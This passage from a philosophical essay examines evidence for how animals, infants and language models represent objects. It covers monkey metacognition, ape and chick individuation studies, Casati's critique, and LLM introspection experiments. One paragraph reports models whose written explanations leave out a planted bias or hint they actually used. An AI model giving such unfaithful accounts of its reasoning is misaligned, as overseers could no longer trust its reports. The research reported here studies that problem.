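Both monkeys fell far short in the affected half of the visual field. They did not fall short with dim targets in the normal half, so poor visibility alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap also remained when Yoshida and Isa accounted for how willing each monkey was to report a target when unsure.

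This is good evidence that the monkeys' vision resembles G.Y.'s. But Yoshida and Isa point out that a human patient who answers yes or no is reporting his awareness, whereas their monkeys were making an economic decision about how to get juice. A monkey that keeps its eyes still may be reporting that it sees nothing, or it may only have learned that moving them isn't worthwhile unless the evidence for a target is strong enough.

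### Monkeys that can decline a test

The report in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton 2001) is about memory. Two monkeys each saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. On two-thirds of trials they could first choose whether to take the test or decline it. On the other third they had to take it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food. The monkeys chose before they saw the test pictures, so they can't have been reacting to how difficult those looked.

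According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys became less accurate as the delay grew, and they declined tests after long delays, but they still did well on the long-delay tests they chose to take. The last result matters most because a monkey that had merely learned to avoid long delays would do no better on the tests it chose than on forced tests after the same delay. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews later studies, which found that monkeys also tend to decline tests when the experimenter has shown them nothing to remember.

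Some experiments in which animals can opt out may still have a simpler explanation. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, describes an animal that must classify a screen as dense or sparse. It might hesitate over a difficult screen, notice that its arm is slow to move, and learn to press the opt-out key whenever this happens. The animal would then be monitoring its body rather than its mind. Comstock accepts this explanation for the early experiments with such screens but not for later, more complex ones. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, similarly distinguishes public signals, which an observer could also detect, from private ones, which only the animal has, and thinks monkeys use both.

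Peter Carruthers doubts that even private signals require an animal to represent its own states. A weak memory might make the monkey less inclined to take the test without the monkey representing the memory as weak. Kammerer and Frankish regard this dispute as unresolved. The method also works better with some species than with others. Hampton reports that brown capuchin monkeys are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to show this behaviour, and that the evidence from pigeons and dogs is fairly weak.

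### What the keys leave out

Even if the monkeys were introspecting, their signals give very little evidence about what kinds of thing their world contains. Touching the white square means, at most, that no light is there. "Light there" is one of Strawson's feature-placing sentences, like "cat here", so a monkey whose world contained only features at places could use the square just as well as one whose world contained objects. Hampton's monkeys could signal whether they remembered a picture, but not whether they remembered it as showing a thing or as an arrangement of colours.

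*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) comes closest to addressing a basic category. Monkeys saw a series of images and then took a test on the order of two of them. They were more accurate when many other images had come between the two, and more likely to decline the test when few had. They therefore seem able to monitor their memory of how events were related, as well as of single events. But a mind that registered only "red here" and then "green there" could also keep track of the order.

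An experimenter could add one key for "object" and another for "cluster of features". She would have to teach the monkey their meanings by example, perhaps with wooden blocks for one key and scattered patches of colour for the other. But a block is also a cluster of features, so the monkey could learn to use both keys correctly by attending to sharp, closed edges. This is Quine's "gavagai" problem again. Evans's reply depends on how speakers combine words, so it doesn't apply to a monkey with two keys and nothing to combine.

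### Borrowed words

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text will continue from an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people. Its developers then train it further to answer questions. It can combine words in many ways, it can handle negation and tense, and it won't describe a brown rabbit with a white tail as a white rabbit. Its use of "rabbit" therefore passes Evans's test. If someone describes the room to it and asks how many things of the table kind there are, it will answer "two".

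But it would give this answer because people write about tables in this way. If its training text had come from Strawson's imaginary community, it would write "more cat" just as fluently when the first cat returned. The answers show the ontology of the people who wrote the text, but not whether the network itself divides up the world in the same way.

Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem. Its training text includes many descriptions of how things look to people, along with philosophers' arguments about whether objects are bundles of properties. A model that outputs "I represent tables as lasting objects" may only be continuing a familiar kind of text.

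One reply is that children also learn to talk from other people, and nobody dismisses what they say as borrowed. But we have other reasons to think that a child's mind resembles the minds of the people who taught her, since she inherited the same kind of eyes and brain and has to get around in the same physical surroundings. Kinship gives us no such reason in the case of a language model.

A model's answer to a question about tables isn't much evidence that it has our ontology, because a model that had learned only the right words would give the same answer. The model may still well have acquired the ontology along with the words. Keeping track of one lasting table may help the network predict a story in which someone leaves a cup on a table and comes back for it an hour later. If the network does this, the ontology is its own, even though it came from us.

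Kammerer and Frankish expect artificial systems that work with people, such as care robots, to need mental concepts close to ours, whereas systems that communicate mainly with one another might develop very different ones. If so, the reports humans understand most easily will tend to come from the systems most likely to have borrowed their terms from humans.

Models' explanations of their own answers also give reason for caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers biased a model towards one answer and then asked it to explain its choice. The explanations usually gave plausible reasons and left out the bias. When researchers planted hints in the question, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. People also give confident but false reasons for their choices, and human writing is full of such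 reasons.

### When does a self-report count as introspective?

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their example, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses, is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. After writing a sentence, a model can correctly identify its own temperature. This report meets the causal condition because the setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

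Song and colleagues (2025) replied that anyone could estimate the temperature by reading the sentence, since a wild one suggests a high temperature. They require privileged access, a way for the model to learn about its states that outsiders lack. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the model's method has to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

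A report about tables would be weak evidence under either proposal. Suppose a model reads a description of the room and reports that it represents the room as containing two tables. To apply Comșa and Shanahan's conditions, we would have to know whether this report is accurate, which requires already knowing how the model represents the room. Song and colleagues' proposal would require the model to do better than an outsider, but an outsider who read the same description would also guess "two tables".

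Singh and colleagues show that an apparent success can fail the outsider test. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models evidence against facts they had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France was Rome rather than Paris. They measured how strongly each answer figured in a model's internal processing, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level for new cases after seeing some labelled examples. For the true answer, Meta's Llama 3 was right 46% of the time and Google's Gemma 3 was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers only on the models' initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these were right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. The models could therefore have succeeded by using facts about the names, perhaps how common they are, without any access to their own "beliefs".

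Binder and colleagues had found more promising evidence in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of it. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. Singh and colleagues accept that this may involve privileged access, but note that the model might just simulate what it would do and report the result. Either way, the reports are about behaviour, and a model could correctly predict that it would answer "two" whether it represented tables or only features at places.

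In another 2025 study, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that the models were relatively small, so the result may not hold for larger ones. But if a model's judgement of a sentence can be so loosely connected with how it processes that sentence, its opinion on whether "more cat" sounds right is poor evidence of how it thinks about cats.

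### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first appeared in 2025) argues that conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from confabulation. He therefore changed models' internal states and asked about the change. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Lindsey found patterns of activation that correspond to known concepts and added one of them to a model's activations. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and asked what it detected. Models sometimes noticed the injection and correctly identified the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best.

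The experimenter controls the state, so he knows what an accurate report would be. This makes the experiment a kind of calibration, like Spener's proposal for human introspection. The text of the prompt also doesn't reveal which concept he injected, so an accurate report requires information from inside the model.

Singh and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the models detected the injection itself. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by registering that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic but left its activations unchanged. They used open models because the version of Claude that Lindsey tested isn't available outside Anthropic.

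Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injected" and "normal", with few false alarms. But both models also often classified the obsession trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". They think developers could probably train models to tell the two interventions apart, and they do not conclude that the models can't introspect.

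Even a model that learned to report its own states accurately might not be representing them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. Its message would be accurate and would depend on internal information, but nothing in the program would represent an activation as an activation. Singh and colleagues therefore look for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's ordinary states, and say that accurate reports alone can't provide that evidence.

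Lederman and Mahowald raise a different worry in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. A model's report would then be even less informative than the monkeys' keys, since it would mean only that something was odd.

Even if future models identified every injected concept correctly, that would not be enough to establish their naive metaphysics. If researchers inject the pattern they have labelled "table" and the model reports a thought about tables, the pattern might represent a kind of lasting thing, or a mixture of flatness, hardness and being at about waist height. "Table" is the natural English word for either, and the researchers chose the label before the experiment began.

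A more informative experiment would change something on which the rival ontologies differ, such as the difference between "another cat" and "the same cat again". Researchers could look inside a model for whatever marks a table in a story as the one mentioned earlier, alter it, and see whether the model then reports a different table. This search is at least possible because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the internal computations of language models are fully observable, unlike those of human brains. If researchers found such a marker and showed that the model relied on it to follow the story, they would have better evidence that the model keeps track of individual tables than anything it could report.

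## Can experiments on behaviour take their place?

Nobody can yet read a chimpanzee's brain closely enough to find whatever represents a particular table. But an experimenter can put a slice of banana in a box, secretly swap it for a slice of carrot, and see whether the chimpanzee keeps searching after it finds the carrot. This doesn't require the experimenter to imagine being a chimpanzee, or the chimpanzee to use words or keys.

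In *Comparative metaphysics*, Rakoczy and Cacchione (2019) use the title term for the study of how different species represent the world's most basic structure, and "developmental metaphysics" for the same study of infants and children. Much of the research is about objects. Cacchione and Rakoczy (2017) give a reason in line with Strawson's views: representing lasting objects is the most basic way of thinking about a world that exists independently of the thinker.

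### Looking and reaching

Researchers mostly use two measures, one of which is looking time. Huang, Chang and colleagues explain in *Predictions about reward outcomes in rhesus monkeys* that infants and animals look longer at surprising events than at expected ones. If a baby watches toys go behind a screen and then stares at what is there when the screen is removed, she may have expected something else. Or she may just like what she sees, so researchers need to know how long babies look at the same toys when they haven't watched them being hidden first.

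The other measure is manual search. The experimenter hides something in a box, lets the animal reach in and find one thing, and records whether it reaches in again. An animal that expects a second thing should keep searching until it finds it, then stop.

Measures of looking and reaching can disagree. Infants look longer when one solid thing seems to pass through another from about two months of age, but they don't reliably use solidity to search for a hidden object until about two and a half years. Rhesus monkeys show a similar gap. If Casati is right that vision and movement might have different ontologies, looking and reaching could be evidence about different parts of the same mind. But *Capuchin monkeys individuate objects based on spatio-temporal and property/kind information* (Kersken, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence from both measures that capuchins can tell objects apart.

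### Spelke objects

The simplest notion of an object in this research is the Spelke object, named after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It is a bounded piece of matter that is cohesive and solid and moves along a continuous path. Each of the two tables in the room is a Spelke object, but their sum isn't, because one table can move without the other. The left half of a table isn't one either, because it has no boundary of its own. The definition doesn't depend on what sort of thing an object is, so a duck and a ball both count.

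Rakoczy and Cacchione review the evidence for each property:

| Property | What it requires | Infants respond to it from | Other animals with some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The object goes on existing out of sight and follows one connected path | About 2.5 months | Apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, wolves, cats, dolphins, crows, ravens, parrots |
| Cohesion | The object holds together as one connected thing | About 2 months | Chimpanzees, capuchins |
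| Solidity | The object doesn't pass through other solid things | About 2 months | Apes, macaques, dogs, pigs, sloth bears, chicks |

The evidence for continuity in animals comes largely from their searches for something they have seen move out of sight, and the evidence for cohesion from studies of how they see partly hidden shapes. For solidity, some researchers hid an object behind or under a board and tested whether animals expected the board to tilt. Apes, long-tailed macaques, pigs and chicks did, but horses seem not to.

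In *Visual Representation in the Wild*, free-ranging rhesus monkeys looked at displays of one or two objects and found it stranger when two distinct objects moved together than when they moved separately. They also used the objects' features to tell where one ended and the other began. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* describes a test of something close to Casati's idea of being all in one piece. Twelve apes, all of which preferred an unbroken breadstick, had to choose between an intact one and a broken one when the only clue was how the sticks' outer ends moved.

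Researchers have also asked whether a thing must hold together for a mind to expect it to last. In some early studies, infants seemed to lose track of sand, or of an object that had come apart. But later studies found that infants and great apes expect the pieces to go on existing. Continuity may therefore be more basic than cohesion. If so, a mind could track portions of matter that are not whole objects.

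Different processes can also lead to success at finding hidden things. Suppose an experimenter carries a hidden toy past three boxes and leaves it in one. A child who has found two boxes empty can work out that the toy is in the third, and children do search faster as fewer boxes remain. Dogs pass some tests like this without speeding up, which suggests that they don't reason by elimination.

### A duck and a ball

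Strawson's feature-placing speakers said "more cat" whether a second cat had arrived or the first had come back. Seeing both cats at once would help tell these cases apart. Knowing that the first cat was black and the second white would also help, but only if one also knew that cats don't change colour while out of the room.

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested whether babies can use this second kind of information. Sortals are concepts that determine what counts as one thing of a sort and what counts as the same one again. For example, "How many are there in this pack?" has no definite answer until someone specifies whether to count cards or suits. Xu and Carey suspected that young infants have only the general sortal "object" and acquire more specific ones, such as "duck" and "ball", later.

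They had first confirmed that 10-month-olds expect two toys if one appears beside each of two screens and nothing crosses the gap between them. The main experiment used only one screen. A toy duck came out on one side and went back, then a ball did the same on the other side. This happened several times, and the baby never saw both toys at once. The experimenter then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. An adult would be surprised to see only one.

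Other babies saw the toys together, one on each side of the screen, before the same routine began. Each baby then repeated the procedure with a toy elephant and a truck. In a later experiment, Xu and Carey compared 10-month-olds with 12-month-olds, using a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book, which most of the babies knew well.

Babies generally prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one. A baby who expected two toys should find one toy more interesting than usual, so a weaker preference for two toys, or none, counted as success.

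| Age and what the babies saw | Extra time spent on two toys, with no build-up | Extra time spent on two toys, after the build-up | Babies who looked longer at two after the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, toys one at a time | 3.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| 10 months, toys together first | 3.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| 10 months, familiar toys one at a time | 2.5 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 13 of 16 |
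| 12 months, familiar toys one at a time | 3.4 seconds | −1.0 seconds | 4 of 16 |

The 10-month-olds had no trouble remembering two toys after seeing them together. But seeing a duck and then a ball had no detectable effect on how many toys they expected. They had noticed the difference, though. In another experiment, babies who saw a duck four times gradually lost interest, while babies who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not. So a mind can notice that what it sees now differs from what it saw before without concluding that there are two things.

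It is less clear what the younger babies did think. Xu and Carey suggest that they had no view about the number of toys, like an adult who passes a leaf on the way to class and sees one in the same spot on the way back, without wondering whether it is the same leaf. Alternatively, the babies may have represented one object that was sometimes yellow and duck-shaped and sometimes white and round. The looking times fit both of these quite different views of the world.

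Other researchers have found that babies succeed earlier at simpler versions of the task, at nine and a half months and in some cases at five and a half. Xu and Carey doubt that the simpler tasks require babies to distinguish kinds.

### Do kinds depend on words?

Babies begin to understand nouns at about the age when they begin to pass the test. Xu and Carey asked parents which of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" their babies understood. Ten-month-olds who knew at most one of the words looked at two toys for 10.1 seconds and at one toy for 6.3. Those who knew two or three looked at both outcomes for 6.0 seconds, much as 12-month-olds did. The comparison included only 23 babies, and parents may misjudge what a baby understands. Xu and Carey call the finding preliminary and say it can't show which ability comes first.

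Later experiments tested the effect of hearing words. In 2002, Fei Xu found that 9-month-olds passed if the experimenter named each toy as it appeared ("Look, a duck!"). In a 2005 study by Xu and two colleagues, 12-month-olds watched an adult look twice into a box whose contents they couldn't see. The babies searched the box longer if she had said two different new nouns than if she had repeated one. Xu proposed that learning nouns gives children the idea that things belong to kinds with hidden essences, and that telling objects apart by kind may therefore be unique to humans.

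Quine had made a stronger claim in 1957, that "the mother, red, and water are for the infant all of a type" (quoted in Rakoczy 2014, *Comparative metaphysics*). He thought children speak of objects only once they have mastered words such as "apple", which apply to one thing at a time. Before that, on his view, a baby's world is much like that of Strawson's feature-placing speakers.

If these claims are right, an animal without language should fail whenever it has to tell objects apart by kind.

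### Apes and chicks

*Ape metaphysics* (Mendes, Rakoczy and Call, 2008) tested this with chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas at Leipzig Zoo. The box had a curtain over the front opening and a false roof where the experimenter could hide food. In the first experiment, 23 apes saw either one grape or two go into the box, but could find only one. They searched longer when they had seen two.

In the second experiment, 24 apes never saw two foods together. An ape watched the experimenter put in one food, such as half a nut. On some trials it found the same food. On others the nut stayed in the false roof, and the ape found a banana slice put there beforehand. The experimenter then closed the door and reopened it for 20 seconds. The apes reached in more often and for longer when they had found the wrong food (p = 0.008 for time spent reaching).

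A disappointed or excited ape might keep reaching without expecting anything in particular. To check this, the experimenter released the missing food through a trapdoor, saying "Look at that!" loudly to cover the sound of its fall. None of the twelve apes that found it immediately reached in again, and they reached less in a final 20-second period. Mendes and colleagues concede that these apes may have been tired by then. But fatigue doesn't explain the main result, and the immediate stop suggests that the apes had found what they were looking for.

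Even newly hatched chicks can tell some objects apart. Chicks become attached to the objects they grow up with and tend to approach the larger group of them. In *Object individuation in 3-day-old chicks*, Fontanari, Rugani and colleagues (2011) gave chicks a choice between two different objects, shown one after the other, and a single object shown three times. Chicks raised with a varied set of objects chose the two different objects, so they can't have been counting appearances. They weren't just attracted to variety either, because when all the objects were in view together, chicks preferred three identical objects to two different ones. But chicks raised with identical objects failed the test with a single object shown three times.

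Rugani and Regolin (2011), in *Object individuation in chicks*, tested chicks with companions and food, two categories that matter a lot to them. They raised 24 chicks with five identical objects each. The chicks then preferred to approach the combination of a familiar object and a mealworm over one stimulus shown twice. Fontanari (2011), in *Object Individuation in Domestic Chicks (Gallus gallus)*, adds that chicks can use colour, shape and size to individuate objects, and suggests that this ability depends on inborn predispositions.

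The apes and chicks show that no animal needs words to pass tests like Xu and Carey's. Hearing "duck" and "ball" may still help a baby pass earlier. But if the tests don't measure what Xu and Carey thought they did, the animals' success doesn't refute the claim about words and kinds.

### Looking for more yellowness

A nut differs from a banana slice in colour, shape, texture and smell, as well as in kind. Mendes and colleagues describe an ape that sees a carrot go into the box and registers "longness" and "orangeness". It then finds a banana, which is long but yellow, and keeps reaching because some orangeness is still missing. This ape is placing features, as Strawson's speakers do when they say "cat here", rather than thinking that the carrot must still be in there.

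The same doubt applies to human babies, since a duck and a ball also differ in looks. *Why Not Just Features?* explains the infant results entirely by such differences. Xu, Carey and a colleague reported evidence against this explanation in 2004. When a red ball and then a green ball came out from behind the screen, 12-month-olds were not surprised to find only one ball. A baby looking for the missing colour should have been surprised. Babies this age seem to treat a difference in colour as less important within a kind than between kinds, although they could also be giving more weight to shape.

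Mendes and colleagues had no similar result for apes in 2008, and there may still be none. There is good reason to think colour matters to primates looking for food. Santos (2001) let rhesus monkeys watch a person eat one of two objects, then offered them new objects of the same substance. The monkeys ignored changes of shape and used colour, along with other properties of the substance, to decide what was edible. In *Efficient search for a face by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees took longer to find a picture of a banana when it was grey.

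Phillips and Santos (2007), in *Evidence for kind representations in the absence of language*, tried to remove the difference in looks. A rhesus monkey watched the experimenter take a white piece out of a coconut or an apple and put it in a box. The piece was fake and looked the same in both cases, as much like apple as like coconut. The monkey then found a real piece of one fruit or the other. Monkeys searched longer when this piece came from a different fruit than the one they had seen the experimenter use.

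The monkeys must therefore have used something besides the look of the white piece. But Phillips and Santos allow that association might explain the result. Seeing a coconut might lead a monkey to expect the taste of coconut, as the sound of a can opener might lead a cat to expect fish. Mendes and colleagues also point out that researchers in the monkey studies counted searching around the box as well as inside it, and didn't check whether monkeys stopped after finding the right fruit.

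### Dyeing the banana

In a well-known experiment, developmental psychologists tell a child about a raccoon that somebody shaves and paints to look like a skunk, then ask what the animal is now. By about the age of four or five, children say it is still a raccoon. This belief that things have a deeper nature, which can survive changes in how they look, is called psychological essentialism.

Researchers have since designed versions without words. In a 2013 study, Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy used soft toys that turned inside out, so that a bunny became a carrot. Half of the 14-month-olds had already played with such a toy. An experimenter put a different one into a box, moved her hands as if turning it inside out, and let the babies search. Only the babies who hadn't played with such a toy searched longer when something with a new appearance came out. The other babies may have thought that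 it was the same toy, or may only have learned that one look often replaces the other.

Cacchione, Hrubesch and colleagues (2016), in *Are apes essentialists?*, gave 14 apes a similar problem with food. The experimenter cut a slice of banana and, on some trials, painted it orange while the ape watched. She put the slice in the box, and the ape found either banana or carrot. The carrots were also painted, so that the dye would not give them a different taste or smell.

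If the apes were looking for missing colour, they should have been satisfied when an orange banana went in and an orange carrot came out. Instead, they searched longer after finding carrot than after finding banana, whether or not the banana had been orange. A difference in colour had no detectable effect on how long they searched, though it did affect how often they reached in, but only when they found banana. Rakoczy wrote before the work was published that the apes took no account of surface similarity at all, which is slightly stronger than the published results support.

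The experiment rules out a search for yellowness alone. But Cacchione and colleagues acknowledge that dye changes only colour, and that the apes may have given more weight to texture or other features. A banana dyed orange is still soft, while a carrot is hard, so the apes could have been searching for something soft.

To deal with this, they changed much more of the food's appearance. In front of 31 apes, the experimenter put a slice of banana and a slice of carrot on separate plates, wrapped both in strips of banana peel and painted the tops yellow. On other trials she made both look like carrot. The apes strongly preferred plain banana to plain carrot, but now they chose no better than chance, except for the bonobos. As a group, the apes did no better when they had watched the whole process than when they hadn't.

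Cacchione and colleagues suspected that the task demanded too much memory for too small a reward. Apes did succeed when the alternative to the banana was a ball of paper disguised as banana, and when the slices were 3 centimetres thick instead of 8 millimetres. Practice doesn't explain this, because when 27 apes later repeated the thick and thin versions in varying order, they passed with thick slices and failed with thin ones.

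This shows that apes can choose food by what they remember about it when its present appearance doesn't help, but not that they think of the food as having an essence. Each slice stayed on its own plate, so an ape could succeed by remembering that there was banana on the left. Cacchione and colleagues reply that if apes were only tracking positions, the version with thin slices should have been trivially easy. But they explain the apes' failure in that version by limits on memory and motivation, which would also affect an ape that was remembering positions.

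### More banana or another banana?

The transformation experiments have a further problem that better disguises would not solve. They try to separate an object's kind from its surface features, whereas Strawson distinguishes things from features and includes kinds, such as gold and cat, among the features. An ape might see through the orange dye, know that the slice is banana, and search because there is still banana in the box. The experiment does not show that the ape is looking for the particular slice it saw rather than for more banana.

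Experiments on movement address this more directly. In *Dynamic Object Individuation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys watched a lemon roll down a ramp and disappear behind a tunnel. A kiwifruit then came out and rolled behind a screen. If the kiwifruit came out just when the lemon should have, the monkeys searched only behind the screen, as if the lemon had turned into a kiwifruit. If it came out after a short pause, they also searched where the lemon had disappeared. People respond to timing similarly when one shape goes behind a barrier and a different one comes out.

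A monkey that had only registered "lemon here" would have had a reason to search behind the tunnel in both cases. The monkeys seem to have followed one item along a path, even though its colour and kind had changed. A defender of the feature-placing account could say that they were following the feature "food", but such a feature is hard to distinguish from a thing, because it keeps its identity along a path and the monkey doesn't expect to find it where it used to be.

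Mendes and colleagues would still not call this thinking about objects in the full sense because, they hold, tracking a Spelke object leaves some questions of identity unanswered, such as whether a statue is the same Spelke object as the lump of clay it was made from. Xu and Carey set a lower standard, and count "bounded physical object" as a sortal because it lets a baby tell one thing from two. Their standard seems more suitable for naive metaphysics, since many adults would also hesitate over the statue, and nobody concludes from this that their metaphysics has no objects.

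## Does favouring objects show that a mind represents objects?

The macaques that searched as if a rolling lemon had turned into a kiwifruit were following one item along a path. A heat-seeking missile does this too, and hardly anyone thinks that its guidance system represents the world as containing aircraft. Following an object successfully is different from representing it as an object, and Casati argues that experiments on what a creature favours are evidence only that it follows objects.

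### Lemons and yellow circles

Psychologists have found many representational advantages for objects. When people look at a shape against a background, they notice the shape more readily than the background, remember the shape's outline but not the background's, and see the edge between them as belonging to the shape. Names for objects make up a large part of every language's vocabulary, which is especially obvious when children are learning to talk.

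Casati considers the typical claim that visual perception favours solid, bounded, three-dimensional bodies moving along continuous paths. This could be a claim about behaviour, meaning that vision tends to succeed with things that fit this description, or a claim about content, meaning that vision represents the world as containing such bodies. Only the claim about content concerns naive metaphysics, but the experiments measure behaviour.

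Suppose some aliens respond with joy to a bright lemon. They might see a three-dimensional thing or only a yellow circle. If nearly everything round and yellow in their surroundings is a lemon, aliens who respond to yellow circles will find lemons just as reliably as aliens who see solid fruit.

An experimenter could show them a flat yellow disc. Casati accepts that controls like this are useful. A baby who seems to respond to the unity of an object may be responding to its convex outline, and an experimenter can find out by using a display that has one without the other. He doubts that controls can settle questions about very abstract categories, but his main argument doesn't depend on this doubt, because he is willing to assume that psychologists know exactly which kinds of thing a creature favours.

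Even then, the content claim also requires an inference to the best explanation. The aliens succeed with objects, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they represent the world as containing objects. Casati offers two other explanations. The aliens may have a mechanism that lemons happen to set off, without representing lemons as anything. Or they may represent lemons as something other than objects, such as yellow circles.

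### Why a mechanism might settle on tables

Casati argues that a mechanism with no notion of an object can still pick out objects reliably because whole objects are the one stable way to divide up a scene.

Vision has to begin with units of some kind. In 1994, Stephen Palmer and Irvin Rock observed that Gestalt psychologists, who study how people group elements into larger patterns, had neglected to ask where the elements come from for over half a century. They proposed that the visual system detects connected patches of uniform quality and treats each as a unit. Casati adds that the patches must be maximal, so half a patch doesn't count as a unit.

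The two tables in the room show why this gives a stable result. If we divide each table into a left half and a right half, there are fifteen ways to sort the four halves into groups. In four of these, every group is in one piece, because each table is either whole or in two separate halves. In two, no table is split, because the tables are either separate or lumped together. Only the grouping that consists of the two tables meets both conditions. If we divide each table into five pieces instead, there are 115,975 groupings, but still only one meets both conditions.

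Casati calls whole objects a "fixed point" because they are both the largest units we can make by joining parts without crossing a gap and the smallest we can make by splitting sums without cutting through continuous material. By contrast, there are endless ways to divide a scene into parts of objects or into scattered sums.

A simple program can find this grouping in a picture of the room. It labels one brown point "1", gives the same label to the brown points next to it, then to the brown points next to those, until it reaches the edge of the brown area. Then it looks for a brown point with no label and starts again with "2". It ends with one number for each table, although it has only compared colours and checked which points are neighbours.

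The program stops where brown meets another colour, and that boundary exists whether or not anything represents a table. The program needs no information about what an object is to stop there, so the argument is not circular. Casati concludes that a visual system could come to favour whole objects because of how it works and what its surroundings are like, without having a concept of a whole object or representing anything as one.

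In *Is the Object Concept Formal?* (2004), Casati applies a similar idea to Zenon Pylyshyn's theory that vision has indexes, which work like mental pointers. A pointer that any property could attract would be useless for guiding action, and a special pointer for dogs would be impractical. Things that are bounded and move as a whole make good targets, and a visual system may pick them out as a by-product of its design. *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2022) describes a continuing dispute about whether such mechanisms have any content, or whether the division into objects is just built into how they operate. The paper argues that they do have content and represent objects somewhat as pictures do.

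The stable division doesn't explain everything babies and animals can do. If someone stood in front of the middle of a table, the program would give the table's two visible ends different numbers, whereas there is evidence that chimpanzees and capuchins see partly hidden shapes as wholes. The program also gets no input from a table that is out of sight, but many animals search for things they can't see. Casati could add a memory to the mechanism, along with rules about how labelled patches move, and still deny that it has a concept of an object. But the more he adds, the less clear it is what the mechanism lacks. If label "1" stays with the first table when a curtain hides it, and guides a search behind the curtain, the label begins to look like a representation of that table.

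### A square and a line

Casati's other explanation is that the creature represents something other than what the psychologist thinks. His example is John Duncan's 1984 experiment on attention in human adults, whose early visual processing counts as an alien system under Casati's definition.

As Casati reports the experiment, people saw drawings of a square with a line superimposed on it. The square varied in size and had a gap on its left or right side, and the line could tilt slightly away from the vertical. Some people judged the square's size and which side had the gap, with no loss of accuracy. Others judged the square's size and the line's tilt, and were less accurate. Psychologists call this a same-object advantage. They assume that vision treats the square and the line as two objects, and that dividing attention between two objects reduces accuracy.

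Casati suggests that vision might instead treat the whole drawing as one object with three parts, the line and the two halves of the square. Either half of the square shows how tall the square is and whether the gap is on that side. People judging only the square therefore need to attend to one part, while people judging the square and the line need to attend to two. The apparent same-object advantage would then be a same-part advantage.

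The results he describes fit both readings, but a different drawing could distinguish between them. An experimenter could put one detail on the left half of the square and another on the right, and ask people to judge both. This should be easy if attention selects the square as a unit, but if it selects the halves, people should do about as badly as they did with the square and the line.

Casati's reading is also fairly close to the one it challenges. On both readings, vision divides the drawing into connected units, and they differ on whether those units are objects or parts of a single object. So the example casts more doubt on the claim that vision favours whole objects over their parts than on the claim that it represents objects at all.

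### The Quinean infant

His other example involves babies and a more radical rival. Xu and Carey describe the original version, which Elizabeth Spelke and Roberta Kestenbaum ran with four-month-olds in 1986. A baby faced two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the left edge of the left screen and went back. Then an identical object came out from the right edge of the right screen and went back. Nothing appeared in the gap. This was repeated until the baby lost interest. The experimenter then removed the screens to reveal either two objects or one.

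When babies see an object appear on each side of a gap and see nothing cross it, they look longer if there turns out to be only one object. Psychologists infer that babies expect an object to follow a continuous path. A single object would have had to cross the gap to appear on both sides, so there must have been two.

The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed in 1997 that the baby might be a Quinean, who accepts any filled portion of space and time as an object, however scattered. Casati develops the idea by suggesting that this baby might represent a single scattered object with one part behind each screen. When the screens are removed, one part is missing, and she stares because she didn't expect the object to lose it. She never considers whether something crossed the gap.

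Since both babies would stare at the same display, we need an independent reason to think that real babies are like Spelke's rather than Hirsch's. Casati worries that this reason will come from the experimenter's own ideas about what objects can do. The experimenter would then be attributing her own metaphysics to the baby and reporting it as a finding.

But the Quinean baby's surprise needs an explanation too. Things lose parts all the time, as when she bites a corner off a biscuit or somebody takes a block from a pile. If she finds it odd that her scattered object has lost a part, this is presumably because a toy-sized piece of matter has vanished without going anywhere. Her expectations then depend on what happens to each connected piece, and the scattered sum has no role in producing them. Evans made a similar complaint about Quine's rival translations of "gavagai", which fit what the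 villagers say without helping to explain it.

A Quinean baby might therefore accept more objects than we do and still give a special role to the ones we notice. She would then be like the universalist philosopher, who believes in the sum of the two tables but doesn't single it out in everyday life. Casati claims only that whole objects have a relative advantage for humans, and they could have the same advantage for her.

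### Does every rival need its own test?

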